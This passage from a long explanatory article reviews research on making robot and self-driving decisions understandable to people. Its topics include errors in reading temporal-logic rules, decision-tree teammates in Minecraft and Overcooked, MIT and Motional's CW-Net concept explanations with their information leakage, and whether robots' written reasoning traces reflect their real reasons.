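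Siu and colleagues don't claim that professionals would score 45% when checking a real robot's specifications. Their participants were new to the game, and formal methods experts rarely check specifications by hand. A certifier would also have software tools, more time and more to lose from a mistake.

### A light that comes on exactly once

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) shows in more detail how people misread such rules. It studies linear temporal logic (LTL), which counts steps instead of seconds and uses statements that are either true or false. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team surveyed students in three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

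One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one step, though not necessarily the first. A common wrong answer was:

eventually (red and next (always (not red)))

This requires that at some step the light is on and from the next step it is off for good. That sounds right, but consider a light that comes on twice:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
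| Red light | Off | On | Off | On | Off |
| On now, and off ever after? | No | No | No | Yes | No |

"Eventually" needs only one "yes," and step 4 provides it. The sequence therefore satisfies the formula even though the light came on twice. People who gave this answer seem to have assumed that "eventually" picks out the first step at which the light is on. A correct formula is:

(not red) until (red and next (always (not red)))

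Now the light has to stay off until the step that passes the test. The light comes on at step 2, which fails the test, so the formula rejects the sequence. If the rule were about a care robot giving someone a tablet, the faulty formula would allow a double dose.

Four of the researchers' answers relied on this mistaken reading of "eventually." Twelve students in one survey and three in another made the same error, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

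Writing formulas was harder than reading them. In the second survey, students got 47% of their translations from English into LTL wrong, and 23% of those from LTL into English. Researchers got 28% and 15% wrong. But someone who translates a formula correctly may not know what it allows. You could put the faulty formula into good English and not notice that it permits two flashes. This may be why the English version didn't help Siu's participants.

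English also adds ambiguities. In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. About half of the students in the second survey missed this in at least one translation. Their reading is natural, because "the arm holds the mug until someone takes it" doesn't normally imply that anyone will.

### A teammate with its rules on the screen

Unlike a certifier, who can spend days on a formula, a co-worker has to read the robot's rules while doing something else. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. A person and a simulated robot had to complete an 89-piece house as quickly as possible. Only the person could build; the robot gathered wood and stone, made tools and planks, and left supplies in a shared chest.

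The robot's policy consisted of decision trees, each of which led to an answer after at most two questions. One tree inferred whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and another used the result to choose the robot's next action. For example, a branch might have the robot chop wood if the person is building and the chest is short of planks. The researchers designed the trees by hand and displayed them with the active branch highlighted. The explanation was faithful because the trees on the screen were the policy that controlled the robot.

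In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood," or the full tree. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked multiple-choice questions about what was happening, how the robot was deciding, and what it would do next or in different circumstances.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, first alone and then three times with the robot, once under each condition. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the program was the same each time. The researchers then divided them by solo building speed into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices." These labels refer to speed at Minecraft, not understanding of decision trees, and even the novices had played for at least 20 hours.

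| Compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what was happening | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Understanding how the robot decided | Better | Better, and better than with the phrase |
| Predicting what it would do | No clear difference | Better |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No clear difference |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both explanations combined) | Slower (both explanations combined) |

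People who only had to watch the robot understood it best with the tree, but the tree didn't help anyone build faster. Novices built significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree.

Paleja and colleagues think the experts lost more time reading than they gained from what they read. The robot was already cooperative, so a good player may have known roughly what to expect from it. Experts who saw both of the robot's trees were also slower than those who saw only the one that chose its actions, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers used building times to infer that reading distracted the experts, and didn't measure where people looked. They also collected workload ratings but don't report a significant difference in them. They divided the participants into novices and experts after collecting the data, and both groups were small, so someone should repeat the experiment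 before designers rely on the difference in their results.

Overall, participants rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see the tree, so some of the people who were slower with explanations probably liked having them.

### Readable and opaque teammates

In a follow-up study, people no longer had to divide their attention between reading and the task. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players make and deliver soup. Fifty people each played four rounds with a computer teammate in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points and were easier to make together.

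This time the trees came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The researchers trained a network shaped like a decision tree and then removed redundant branches, which left trees with only two and three end points. One group saw the tree between rounds, and another group played with the same tree without seeing it. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores.

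People had time to read between rounds, so distraction can't easily explain this result. Perhaps a tree with two or three end points contained little that players couldn't learn by watching their teammate. Players could also respond to it only by changing their own play. But each group had only ten people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Another group played with an ordinary neural network whose workings nobody could read. In the kitchen with the barrier, these teams outscored every group with a tree. In the other kitchen, they outscored every such group except one that could edit its tree, and the difference from that group wasn't significant. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the network was a better player to begin with. With simulated partners, it scored about 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and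 171 for the trees. It had also trained with a wider range of partners.

The performance loss of 22% in one kitchen and 42% in the other is real, but it comes from how hard it is to train good trees. When both players followed a simple cooperative strategy that the researchers had programmed by hand, they scored 408 in the second kitchen, well above the network's score. A readable policy can therefore play well if somebody finds the right one.

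A language model may be able to help with the search. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system for the same game. A language model writes a tree in text, turns it into a program and revises it using feedback from earlier versions. One part of the tree infers what the partner is doing and another chooses an action, much like the two trees in Minecraft. If this produces stronger trees, it would reduce the loss in performance, but larger trees might take longer to read.

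### Who is reading, and for what?

Readability depends on the reader as well as the representation. A short phrase that helped slower Minecraft players doesn't seem to have helped faster ones. In the cooking game, people who already knew decision trees improved more over the rounds in the second kitchen. Bobu and colleagues' table marks feature sets and graphs as readable but leaves out who is reading them and for what purpose.

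Readable rules may still be better than the alternatives. Siu's participants weren't tested on a list of a network's activations, but they would probably have scored below 45% with one. Software can also prove that a plan obeys a formula, whether or not people can read it. However, as Greenman and colleagues point out, the software will apply a mistaken formula just as it would a correct one. It could prove that the care robot obeys the "exactly one tablet" rule, and the patient could still get two tablets. Somebody has to compare the rule with what people want, and Siu's participants did badly at that step.

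Even someone who understands a tree perfectly has to look away from the work to read it. The Minecraft results suggest showing a few words during the task and the full tree before or after it. An experienced co-worker may want to turn off the words too.

### Can training solve the problem?

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people did badly because they had only just learned the notation. They used active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through material themselves. One group had no active learning, another had it, and a third also received feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study, but the three groups didn't differ significantly, so the training can't explain the higher figure.

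Longer training might help more. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter with Z, another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Even these trained readers sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning. Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, who practise finding ways to break rules rather than writing them.

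In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) present an automated tutor that builds on years of research into how people misunderstand LTL and adapts to each learner's strengths and weaknesses. The tutor could plausibly correct the mistaken reading of "eventually." But a person who understands every operator can still forget that a mug might be upside down, so a better understanding of LTL would remove only some of the errors.

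### Better formats and interactive checking

Changing the format has helped in at least one small case. In the software used in Greenman's course, the operator "after" meant "in the next step." Students used it as they would in English, to connect two events, and the software accepted the resulting formulas even though they didn't mean what the students intended. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state," and their later data suggest the new name was an improvement. Replacing whole formulas with English or trees did not produce a similar benefit in Siu's experiment.

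A more promising change is to show people what a rule allows. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting example plans next to the specification, or asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one they are shown. Bad examples may be especially useful. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes a review of 35 papers about teaching and robots. The review's lead author, Serena Booth, argues that people need to see a robot's mistakes to learn what it can't do. Both groups based their proposals on psychology, and neither had tested them on robot specifications when it made them.

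*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the STL Debugger, in which an engineer writes a formula, uses generated examples to check what it means, and revises it when the examples don't match the intention. Its developers used it to write formulas for dangerous driving situations and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is encouraging, but people who built the tool and know the logic are unusually good at using it.

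The best experimental evidence for interaction comes from the group in the cooking game that could edit the tree between rounds, by adding or removing questions and changing what the teammate did. In the second kitchen, these players did better than people who only saw the tree, and their scores improved significantly over the four rounds. Their ratings of the editor ranged from good to poor. Scores also improved significantly in a group whose teammate retrained itself for five minutes between rounds, so people may have benefited partly from having a teammate that changed at all.

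People could also avoid reading the rules. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the person only labels sequences of events as acceptable or not and answers questions in ordinary language, while the program works out the formula. For the red light, such a program could show the sequence off, on, off, on, off, and anyone who rejected it would rule out the faulty formula without seeing any logic.

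Greenman's results suggest this may be easier. When students in the second survey judged whether a given sequence satisfied a given formula, only about 12% of their answers showed a misconception, compared with the 47% of formulas they wrote incorrectly. Judging a sequence against your own wishes should be easier still, because you don't have to interpret a formula. But the person can only judge the cases the program shows. If none of its candidate rules involves the mug's tilt, the program may never show a case where the mug arrives upside down.

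## A self-driving car that decides through named concepts

A network that drives a car is far too large to display on a screen, unlike the decision trees in the Minecraft experiment. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, kept the large network but made its last step depend on named concepts such as "close to cyclist." They showed those concepts to a safety driver in a real car. The team, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, called the system CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

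### Scoring paths by how human they look

The car first turns its sensor readings into a list of objects on a map, much as the car in Tempe did. A planner then receives this list and chooses a path. CW-Net changes only the planner, a neural network that works in four steps:

1. It turns the list of objects into an embedding of the scene.
2. It generates a set of candidate paths.
3. It combines the scene with each candidate, which gives one embedding per path.
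4. Its last layer, the reward layer, turns each of these embeddings into a single score. The car follows the path with the highest score.

A high score means the path resembles one a human driver would take. The researchers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from people's behavior. An engineer can read this planner's inputs and outputs, but if the car stops for no visible reason, the engineer learns only that stopping scored higher than driving on.

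CW-Net replaces the last layer with two new ones. The first is a classifier that rates every candidate path's embedding on each named concept. The second computes the path's score from those ratings and receives nothing else:

original planner: score of path i = R(zᵢ)

CW-Net: score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ))

Here zᵢ is the embedding of the scene combined with path i, R is the old reward layer, C is the concept classifier and R′ is the new reward layer.

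Suppose the car comes up behind a stopped delivery van. In this simplified example with invented numbers, R′ is a weighted sum of two concepts: 3 × "approaching stopped vehicle" − 1 × "close to another vehicle."

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Steer around it | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Drive on | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

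The first weight is positive because people in the training recordings usually stopped in such scenes, so a path that fits those scenes well resembles human driving. The car stops, and the display shows the chosen path's ratings, 90% and 10%. The driver doesn't see the ratings of the two rejected paths, although the car stopped because of the differences between the three paths' ratings.

### What the new layers learn

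The researchers trained the two new layers together and froze the rest of the network, so the candidate paths and their embeddings did not change. The classifier learned from scenes labelled by type of situation. The new reward layer learned to pick the path the original planner would have picked.

CW-Net therefore imitates the original planner, including its mistakes, which is useful in a tool for finding them. The concepts explain CW-Net's choices, but the original planner may have made the same choices in another way, since its reward layer could use anything in the embedding.

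CW-Net grew out of the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which compares the present situation with particular recorded examples and gives explanations of the form "this looks like that earlier scene." CW-Net compares the situation with whole types of scene instead. Kenny and colleagues say this makes the method more robust and shows engineers which part of the training data is influencing the car. The drawback is that CW-Net can identify a scene as resembling "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't show why. With a particular example, an engineer could at least look for what the two scenes have in common.

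### Nearly identical driving, inaccurate concepts

The researchers first tested both planners on nuPlan, a large public benchmark, in closed-loop simulation, where each of the car's movements affects the situation it faces next. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan contest, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. The 2024 version of the paper reports a difference of less than 1% between the two planners on every measure, but two entries in its results differ by 1.1% and 1.3%, both in CW-Net's favour.

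The classifier did much worse. On scenes it hadn't seen in training, its average accuracy was 54%. On average, it caught 77% of the real cases (its recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (its precision). If 100 scenes in a large test set involved a stopped vehicle, a classifier with these averages would catch 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms, so a driver who trusted its detections would be wrong about three times in four.

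MIT News writes that training on 130 million labelled examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many different settings. But The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

A false rating can still be a faithful explanation. If the classifier wrongly rates a scene as "approaching stopped vehicle" and the car brakes because of that rating, the display still shows why the car braked. Cases like this may be the most useful ones for an engineer looking for faults.

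The car's good driving is more puzzling, given how poor its concepts were. If it braked every time the classifier falsely detected a stopped vehicle, it would make little progress. The table suggests that the car can avoid this because a false alarm that raises the ratings of all three paths equally doesn't change their order, or how the car drives. The car's choice depends on how the ratings differ between paths, and people can tell little about those differences from the concept's name.

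### Three stops and three wrong guesses

Kenny and colleagues then ran CW-Net in a real Motional car on a closed course and in a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. A screen showed the map, the detected objects, the planned path and the concept ratings as percentages. Writing for Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) explains that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. In each of three situations, the driver began with a reasonable but wrong belief about the car.

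In the first case, the test car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. But the screen showed a high rating for "close to another vehicle," which suggested that the cars parked nearby were the reason. The driver took over, moved the test car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The rating fell and the car drove off. This supports the explanation that the parked cars made it stop, although moving the test car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test.

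At another location, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But shortly before each stop, the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, though there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone and repeated the run. The car stopped in the same place, and the curves for its speed and for the concept rating were almost the same as before. After the two runs were aligned in time, the distance was 1.6 between the speed curves and 1.12 between the rating curves, compared with an average of over 200 for randomly chosen events.

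Removing the cone ruled out the driver's explanation but didn't show what the planner had mistaken for a stopped vehicle. Something else at that spot presumably resembled the labelled scenes, and an engineer would have to keep changing the surroundings, or the planner's list of objects, to find it. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when this rating rose above 50%, which fits the explanation but is only a correlation.

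The third situation is the most worrying because the car appeared to behave well. The driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe, and the car stopped every time. The rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout, although it was natural to assume from the stops that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. Over several runs the driver noticed the low rating and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

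The researchers later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based safety system had overruled it. The driver's extra caution was warranted in the strict sense that it came from evidence of a real fault. A display of only the detected objects would have falsely reassured the driver, because it would have shown the cyclist.

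These tests suit an engineer better than a driver, because two other people were in the car, the driver could repeat each situation, and nobody had to interpret a percentage in the last second before a collision. The Rundown reports that the project's page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested with few scenarios and one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the ratings and that a commercial display must not distract them.

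### Giving up a wrong belief

To test more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 participants. Everyone learned the driver's first belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone. One group then received the CW-Net explanation, and the other received a generic one so that both groups had something to read. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's belief.

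Average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 without it. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of explanations.

Agreement was easy to lower, though. Someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle will naturally agree less that the cone was to blame, and a false explanation naming another cause would probably have lowered agreement too. The study shows that people understood and accepted the message, but the evidence that it was true has to come from the road tests and the design of the network.

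The published version includes a better test, in which people predict what the car will do. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 people without that expertise. Another analysed 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. That is a more demanding comparison than the one in the bottle-opening experiment, where the control group saw only the video. The concepts still improved predictions, even when the car did something surprising. However, a person was driving when the team recorded the public-road scenes for this study, so it is weaker evidence of whether a safety driver could predict a failure and step in while the planner was in control. No one yet knows whether the display would reduce crashes.

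### Which decisions the concepts explain

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the new reward layer receives only the concept ratings, so anything that affects the choice between candidate paths must do so through them. Like FERL's weighted features, and unlike translated labels, the ratings are used to make the decision.

The guarantee covers only the choice among candidate paths. An earlier part of the network proposes those paths, and if they all involve braking, the car will brake whatever the concepts are. The researchers dropped a fourth road test because the path generator, rather than the concept on the display, had caused the braking. A later safety system can also overrule the chosen path, as it did for the cyclist.

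The parked-car test is also limited because it used a variant of CW-Net that computed the concepts in parallel with the driving decision, so the ratings on the screen didn't determine the path. They may have correctly described how the planner represented the scene, but the architecture didn't guarantee that "close to another vehicle" caused the stop. Of the three published tests, only the one with the cone shows a concept rating contributing to the decision to stop.

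Even if the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the braking, it may also contain information about things other than stopped vehicles.

### A rating that carries more than its name

CW-Net borrows from concept bottleneck models, networks with a layer in which each number has to predict one named concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that this layer can let through more than the concepts, although it is meant to let through nothing else. Training forces each number to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information too, a problem researchers call information leakage. In the worst case, a single number could encode the whole input.

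In a hypothetical network, one raw score stands for "approaching stopped vehicle." A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. The display converts the score s into a percentage with the usual formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

| Scene | Raw score | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, wet road | 4 | 98% |
| Stopped vehicle, dry road | 2 | 88% |
| No stopped vehicle, wet road | −2 | 12% |
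| No stopped vehicle, dry road | −4 | 2% |

An accuracy check will find no errors in the classifier, because every score has the right sign, but the score also depends on whether the road is wet. The next layer can learn to brake early whenever the score is above 3, which happens only with a stopped vehicle on a wet road. A driver who sees 98% instead of 88% will think the network is more confident about the vehicle, when the difference comes entirely from the wet road.

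Leakage also spoils a common test of whether a concept matters, in which engineers overwrite the concept's score and see whether the output changes. Almudévar and colleagues explain that engineers usually take the replacement values from near the bottom and top of the scores' normal range, which here would be −4 and 4. Setting the score to −4 in the first scene has the same effect as removing the vehicle and drying the road at the same time. If the car no longer brakes early, it isn't clear which change was responsible. Kenny and colleagues avoided this problem in the road tests by changing the real scene.

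CW-Net almost certainly has some leakage, because its labels describe types of situation. All the candidate paths in the delivery-van example belong to the same situation, so ratings that depended only on the situation would be identical in all three rows, and the car would have no basis for choosing a path. The ratings must therefore contain information about the paths themselves. Some of this may fit the names quite well, since driving on does bring the car closer to the van. But the reward layer also learned to copy every choice of the original planner, so training strongly favored putting any useful detail about the paths into the ratings.

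The percentages can hide part of this detail because, in the 2024 version's formula, the reward layer receives raw scores. Scores of −5 and −8 would both appear as less than 1%, but they could affect the reward layer's output very differently. So the low cyclist rating wasn't enough to prove that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, and it took the later analysis of the planner's inputs to show that.

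### What it costs to remove the leak

When the named concepts don't contain everything the task depends on, a concept model performs well only with leakage. Almudévar and colleagues think this is typical of real tasks. Removing the leakage then removes information the model was using, and several remedies address this loss differently.

The simplest fix is to round every score to yes or no before the last layer. The four scores become yes, yes, no and no, which removes the information about the wet road. The model then has to treat both scenes with a stopped vehicle alike. If early braking is right on wet roads and wrong on dry ones, it will be wrong in one of the four scenes, whereas the leaky model was right in all of them.

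The loss could be much worse in CW-Net. Rounding the numbers in the delivery-van table turns every row into "yes" for the stopped vehicle and "no" for closeness. All three paths then score 3, so the planner can't choose between stopping and driving into the van. Researchers could test how much CW-Net depends on leakage by rounding the ratings, retraining the last layer and measuring how much the driving deteriorates.

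Almudévar and colleagues propose a gentler method. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty during training:

penalty = γ × (raw score − target)²

The target score is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each score in the wet-road table is 1 away from its target. As γ rises, training pulls the four scores towards 3, 3, −3 and −3, and the gap between wet and dry roads shrinks. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes any remaining gap harder to use. A designer can choose how much leakage to tolerate, but the car can no longer use the information that the penalty removes.

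Concept embeddings instead represent each concept with a richer set of numbers to recover lost accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues warn that this can increase leakage and make the model even less interpretable than an ordinary concept model. Concept embeddings would be a poor choice for anyone who wants the name on the display to describe what the car used.

The remaining option is to add named concepts for more of the information that affects the car's driving. With "wet road" as a second concept, the first score no longer has to carry that information, and the driver can see it. CW-Net would also need concepts for the paths, such as "brakes gently" or "passes within a metre of a vehicle." Software could calculate many of these labels from the path and the list of objects. The added concepts might preserve driving performance, but they would make the display longer. The penalty or the rounding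 would still be necessary, because adding a concept doesn't stop the other scores from carrying extra information.

### The price of the labels

Each of the 130 million scenes that MIT News describes has several concept labels. Labelling them by hand would take about 36,000 hours at one second per scene, or some 18 years of full-time work, so software presumably assigned most of the labels. "Close to another vehicle" may therefore mean within a distance set by a labelling rule that the safety driver has never seen.

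Labels may not transfer well either. Keser (2023), in *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, found that concept models for driving images were too sensitive to changes of setting, so a developer couldn't reuse costly labels even for similar conditions. Keser proposed filtering out irrelevant colour information before the images reach the concept model. CW-Net works from a list of objects, so a change in colour shouldn't affect it directly, but a city with different road layouts or driving habits might.

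Choosing scenes carefully could reduce the number of labels needed. If a cyclist appears in one scene in 200, a person who labels 1,000 random scenes will find a cyclist in only about five. As with feature traces, a developer could ask people to label only the scenes on which several trained classifiers disagree most. This works only if the classifiers receive the relevant information, because classifiers that all lack cyclist inputs may all confidently miss a cyclist. A vision-language model could also label scenes from camera images, and people could then check a sample. Its systematic mistakes would become part of what the concept means, so the sample should include plenty of rare and dangerous scenes.

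Adding concepts to a trained network saves retraining as well as labelling time. The planner has already learned to drive from 80 hours of expert driving, so the engineers only have to train two small layers. If the concept list turns out to be wrong, they can replace those layers without retraining the planner. A network that learns concepts and driving together might have to be retrained entirely after such a change, and the engineers would then have to test its driving again from the beginning. With CW-Net, they can compare the car's driving with the original planner's.

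The frozen network limits what the new layers can learn, though. The classifier could not have learned a reliable cyclist concept from any number of labels, because the layers beneath it never received the necessary inputs. CW-Net gave the safety driver a reason for caution with little extra work, but to repair the planner, the engineers would have to add those inputs and retrain the frozen network.

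## Robots that write out their reasons before acting

CW-Net can only display the concepts that its engineers listed. A vision-language-action model is built on a model that can already produce text, so engineers can train it to write a few sentences about the scene and its plan, then choose a movement with those sentences as part of its input. Most people can read this text, called a reasoning trace, and correct it in ordinary words. Checking whether it gives the real reason for the movement is harder, and writing it takes time.

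### From image to text to movement

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They started with OpenVLA, a freely available VLA that outputs movements one token at a time, the way a language model outputs text. In text, a token is usually a word or part of a word. OpenVLA uses seven tokens for each movement, and each token sets one part of the movement, such as how far the gripper goes sideways, to one of 256 values.

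Zawalski and colleagues trained the model to write a trace before those seven tokens. If the instruction is "put the mug on the coaster," the trace might contain:

1. The task in other words.
2. A plan: move to the mug, grasp it, move to the coaster, let go.
3. The current step, with a reason: the robot isn't holding the mug yet, so it should move to the mug.
4. The next movement, with a reason: the mug is to the left of the gripper, so move left.
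5. The gripper's position in the image, in pixels.
6. The name of each object and the corners of a box around it.

The model generates each token from everything that came before it, so the trace becomes part of the input for the movement:

P(trace, movement | image, instruction) = P(trace | image, instruction) × P(movement | trace, image, instruction)

The last factor still includes the image and the instruction, so the movement can depend on the generated text, but the network can also compute the movement directly from the image without using that text.

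The training recordings contained over 2.5 million steps, far too many for people to annotate, so the researchers used software. One model described each scene, another located the objects, and a program used the next four recorded steps to work out which way the arm was moving. Google's Gemini then received the instruction, the scene description and the movements, and wrote the plan, the current step and the short reasons. The process took seven days and required almost no human labelling.

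However, Gemini wrote each reason after being told where the arm went. People steered the arm by remote control in these recordings, and nobody asked them why they moved it as they did. The VLA therefore learned to write plausible reasons for movements, but its training included no check that they were the true ones.

### What the text added

The researchers tested each model in 314 trials on a real robot arm, including tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions and positions. With the usual camera view, the model that wrote traces succeeded in 66% of trials and the same model without traces in 44%. With a new camera view, the rates were 64% and 30%. Writing traces raised the success rate by an average of 28 percentage points, without any new robot recordings. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task reached 48% with either view. Much of the gain therefore came from stating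 where things were and which way to move.

The traces also helped explain failures. When the robot reached for a hammer after someone asked for a screwdriver, the trace showed that it had labelled the hammer "screwdriver." Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another, though they found its movements usually matched its text.

They then tested whether a person could correct the robot through the trace. On the hardest tasks, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, the robot had succeeded only 32% of the time. In the new trials, an operator could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall." ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the robot used the rewritten trace for the next five steps. Its success rate rose to 80%. Two VLAs without traces gained less when ChatGPT worked the same kind of remark into their instructions.

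This is good evidence that the text can affect what the robot does, but weaker evidence that it helps the operator understand the robot, because the test measured the robot's success and not what the operator learned from the trace. The operator could also see the robot and may have noticed the problem without reading the trace. The correction lasts only five steps before the robot goes back to writing its own traces, whereas a feature that someone teaches with FERL stays in the robot's reward.

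### Reasoning models in 2026

Two more recent models appear in much of the 2026 research on whether traces can be trusted. DeepThinkVLA controls a robot arm and writes a new trace before every ten movements. It succeeded in 97.3% of attempts at ten simulated tabletop tasks in Trinh, Azam and colleagues' *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026). Alpamayo is a family of NVIDIA driving models that write a short explanation and then output the car's path.

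The reasoning traces these robots write are much less reliable than their success rate at tasks suggests. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to compare traces with the camera images, and it judged 24.1% of Alpamayo 1.5's traces and 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's to be wrong. The usual rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose scenes in which the robot's model contradicted itself when asked several times. But DeepThinkVLA completed about 79% of its tasks in a harder version of the simulator, so it probably often does the right thing after writing something false.

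### Text can help without being the reason

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning, which gives the real cause of a movement, from functional reasoning, which only has to make the robot perform better. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and a car writes that it will change lanes because the next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed. If this is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane once someone removes the tree from the image. A car could fail this test and still drive better because it learned to write such sentences.

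In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) considered three explanations for why reasoning traces help. Learning to write them might improve the network's internal representation, seeing them in training might break a hard problem into easier steps, or the extra tokens might just give the network more computation. The researchers trained a different version of a small VLA to test each explanation on 90 simulated tasks.

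| How the robot learned | Change in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First to write traces, then to move | +5.4 |
| To write traces and to move at the same time, from separate examples | +1.9 |
| To move with traces in view, but never to write them | +2.9 |
| To move with meaningless filler tokens in place of traces | −3.8 |

The first three versions wrote nothing while controlling the robot, so their gains must have come from training. Extra computation by itself didn't help, at least in this small model.

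The researchers trained another version on full traces but randomly left the traces out of some examples, so it could work with or without text. Without writing anything, it succeeded in 89.4% of the standard tasks, compared with 90.8% for a robot that always wrote a trace. The text seems to have been almost unnecessary on these tasks. The other robot may still have used its traces, since a network that always has the text may come to rely on it. But better performance isn't evidence that the text is faithful.

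### A chain with five links to check

Foutter and colleagues describe what a faithful driving model would look like. It would work through a chain:

observation → description → justification → decision → movement

For example, the camera images lead to the description "a pedestrian is crossing," which leads to the justification "the car has to give way," then the decision "brake and stay in the lane," and finally a list of positions for the car to pass through. In the strictest version, each step depends only on the one before it:

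P(text, movement | observation) = P(description | observation) × P(justification | description) × P(decision | justification) × P(movement | decision)

If a car's movement depended only on its written decision, replacing "stay in the lane" with "turn right" would force the car to turn right. CW-Net's last layer has this property, since it receives only the concept ratings. VLAs generally don't, because they also use the image to produce the movement. They probably need the image, since the word "brake" doesn't specify how hard to brake or where the pedestrian is.

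Testing whether a model works this way requires changing its text and watching what happens, which is hard to do throughout training. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a simpler check. They add a fifth link to the four in the chain, between the justification and the movement. They then check whether the two ends of each link fit together in meaning, and a trace passes only if all five links do.

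A faithful trace has to pass the consistency check. If the justification is "the car has to give way" and the decision is "keep the same speed," the decision can't have followed from the justification. This proof assumes that when one step causes the next, the two also match in meaning. A network in which the word "brake" always made the car accelerate would fail the check even though its text caused its movement. But nobody would want that text as an explanation, so the assumption does little harm.

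A trace can pass all five checks without giving the robot's actual reasons, because the network can still compute the movement directly from the image. The car that braked for its dashboard light while its screen showed a pedestrian as the reason could write such a trace.

### Driving that improved without better reasons

To see whether reasoning and driving improve together, Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 recorded driving samples, one trained by imitation and the other trained further by reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at each image with both versions' explanations and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

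The further training often improved the car's path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the explanation also improved, but some of the groups compared were small, and the researchers call the connection inconclusive. Even so, a car that drives better may not be giving better reasons.

Foutter and colleagues then rewarded consistency directly. They trained a model called Pinocchio to judge each of the five links, using labels from Gemini, and used its judgments as part of the reward for a separate driving model. The driving model learned from about 100,000 scenes in the United States. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

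| What the further training rewarded | Traces with all five links consistent | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| An accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| An accurate path and consistent links | 61.4% | 4.32 |

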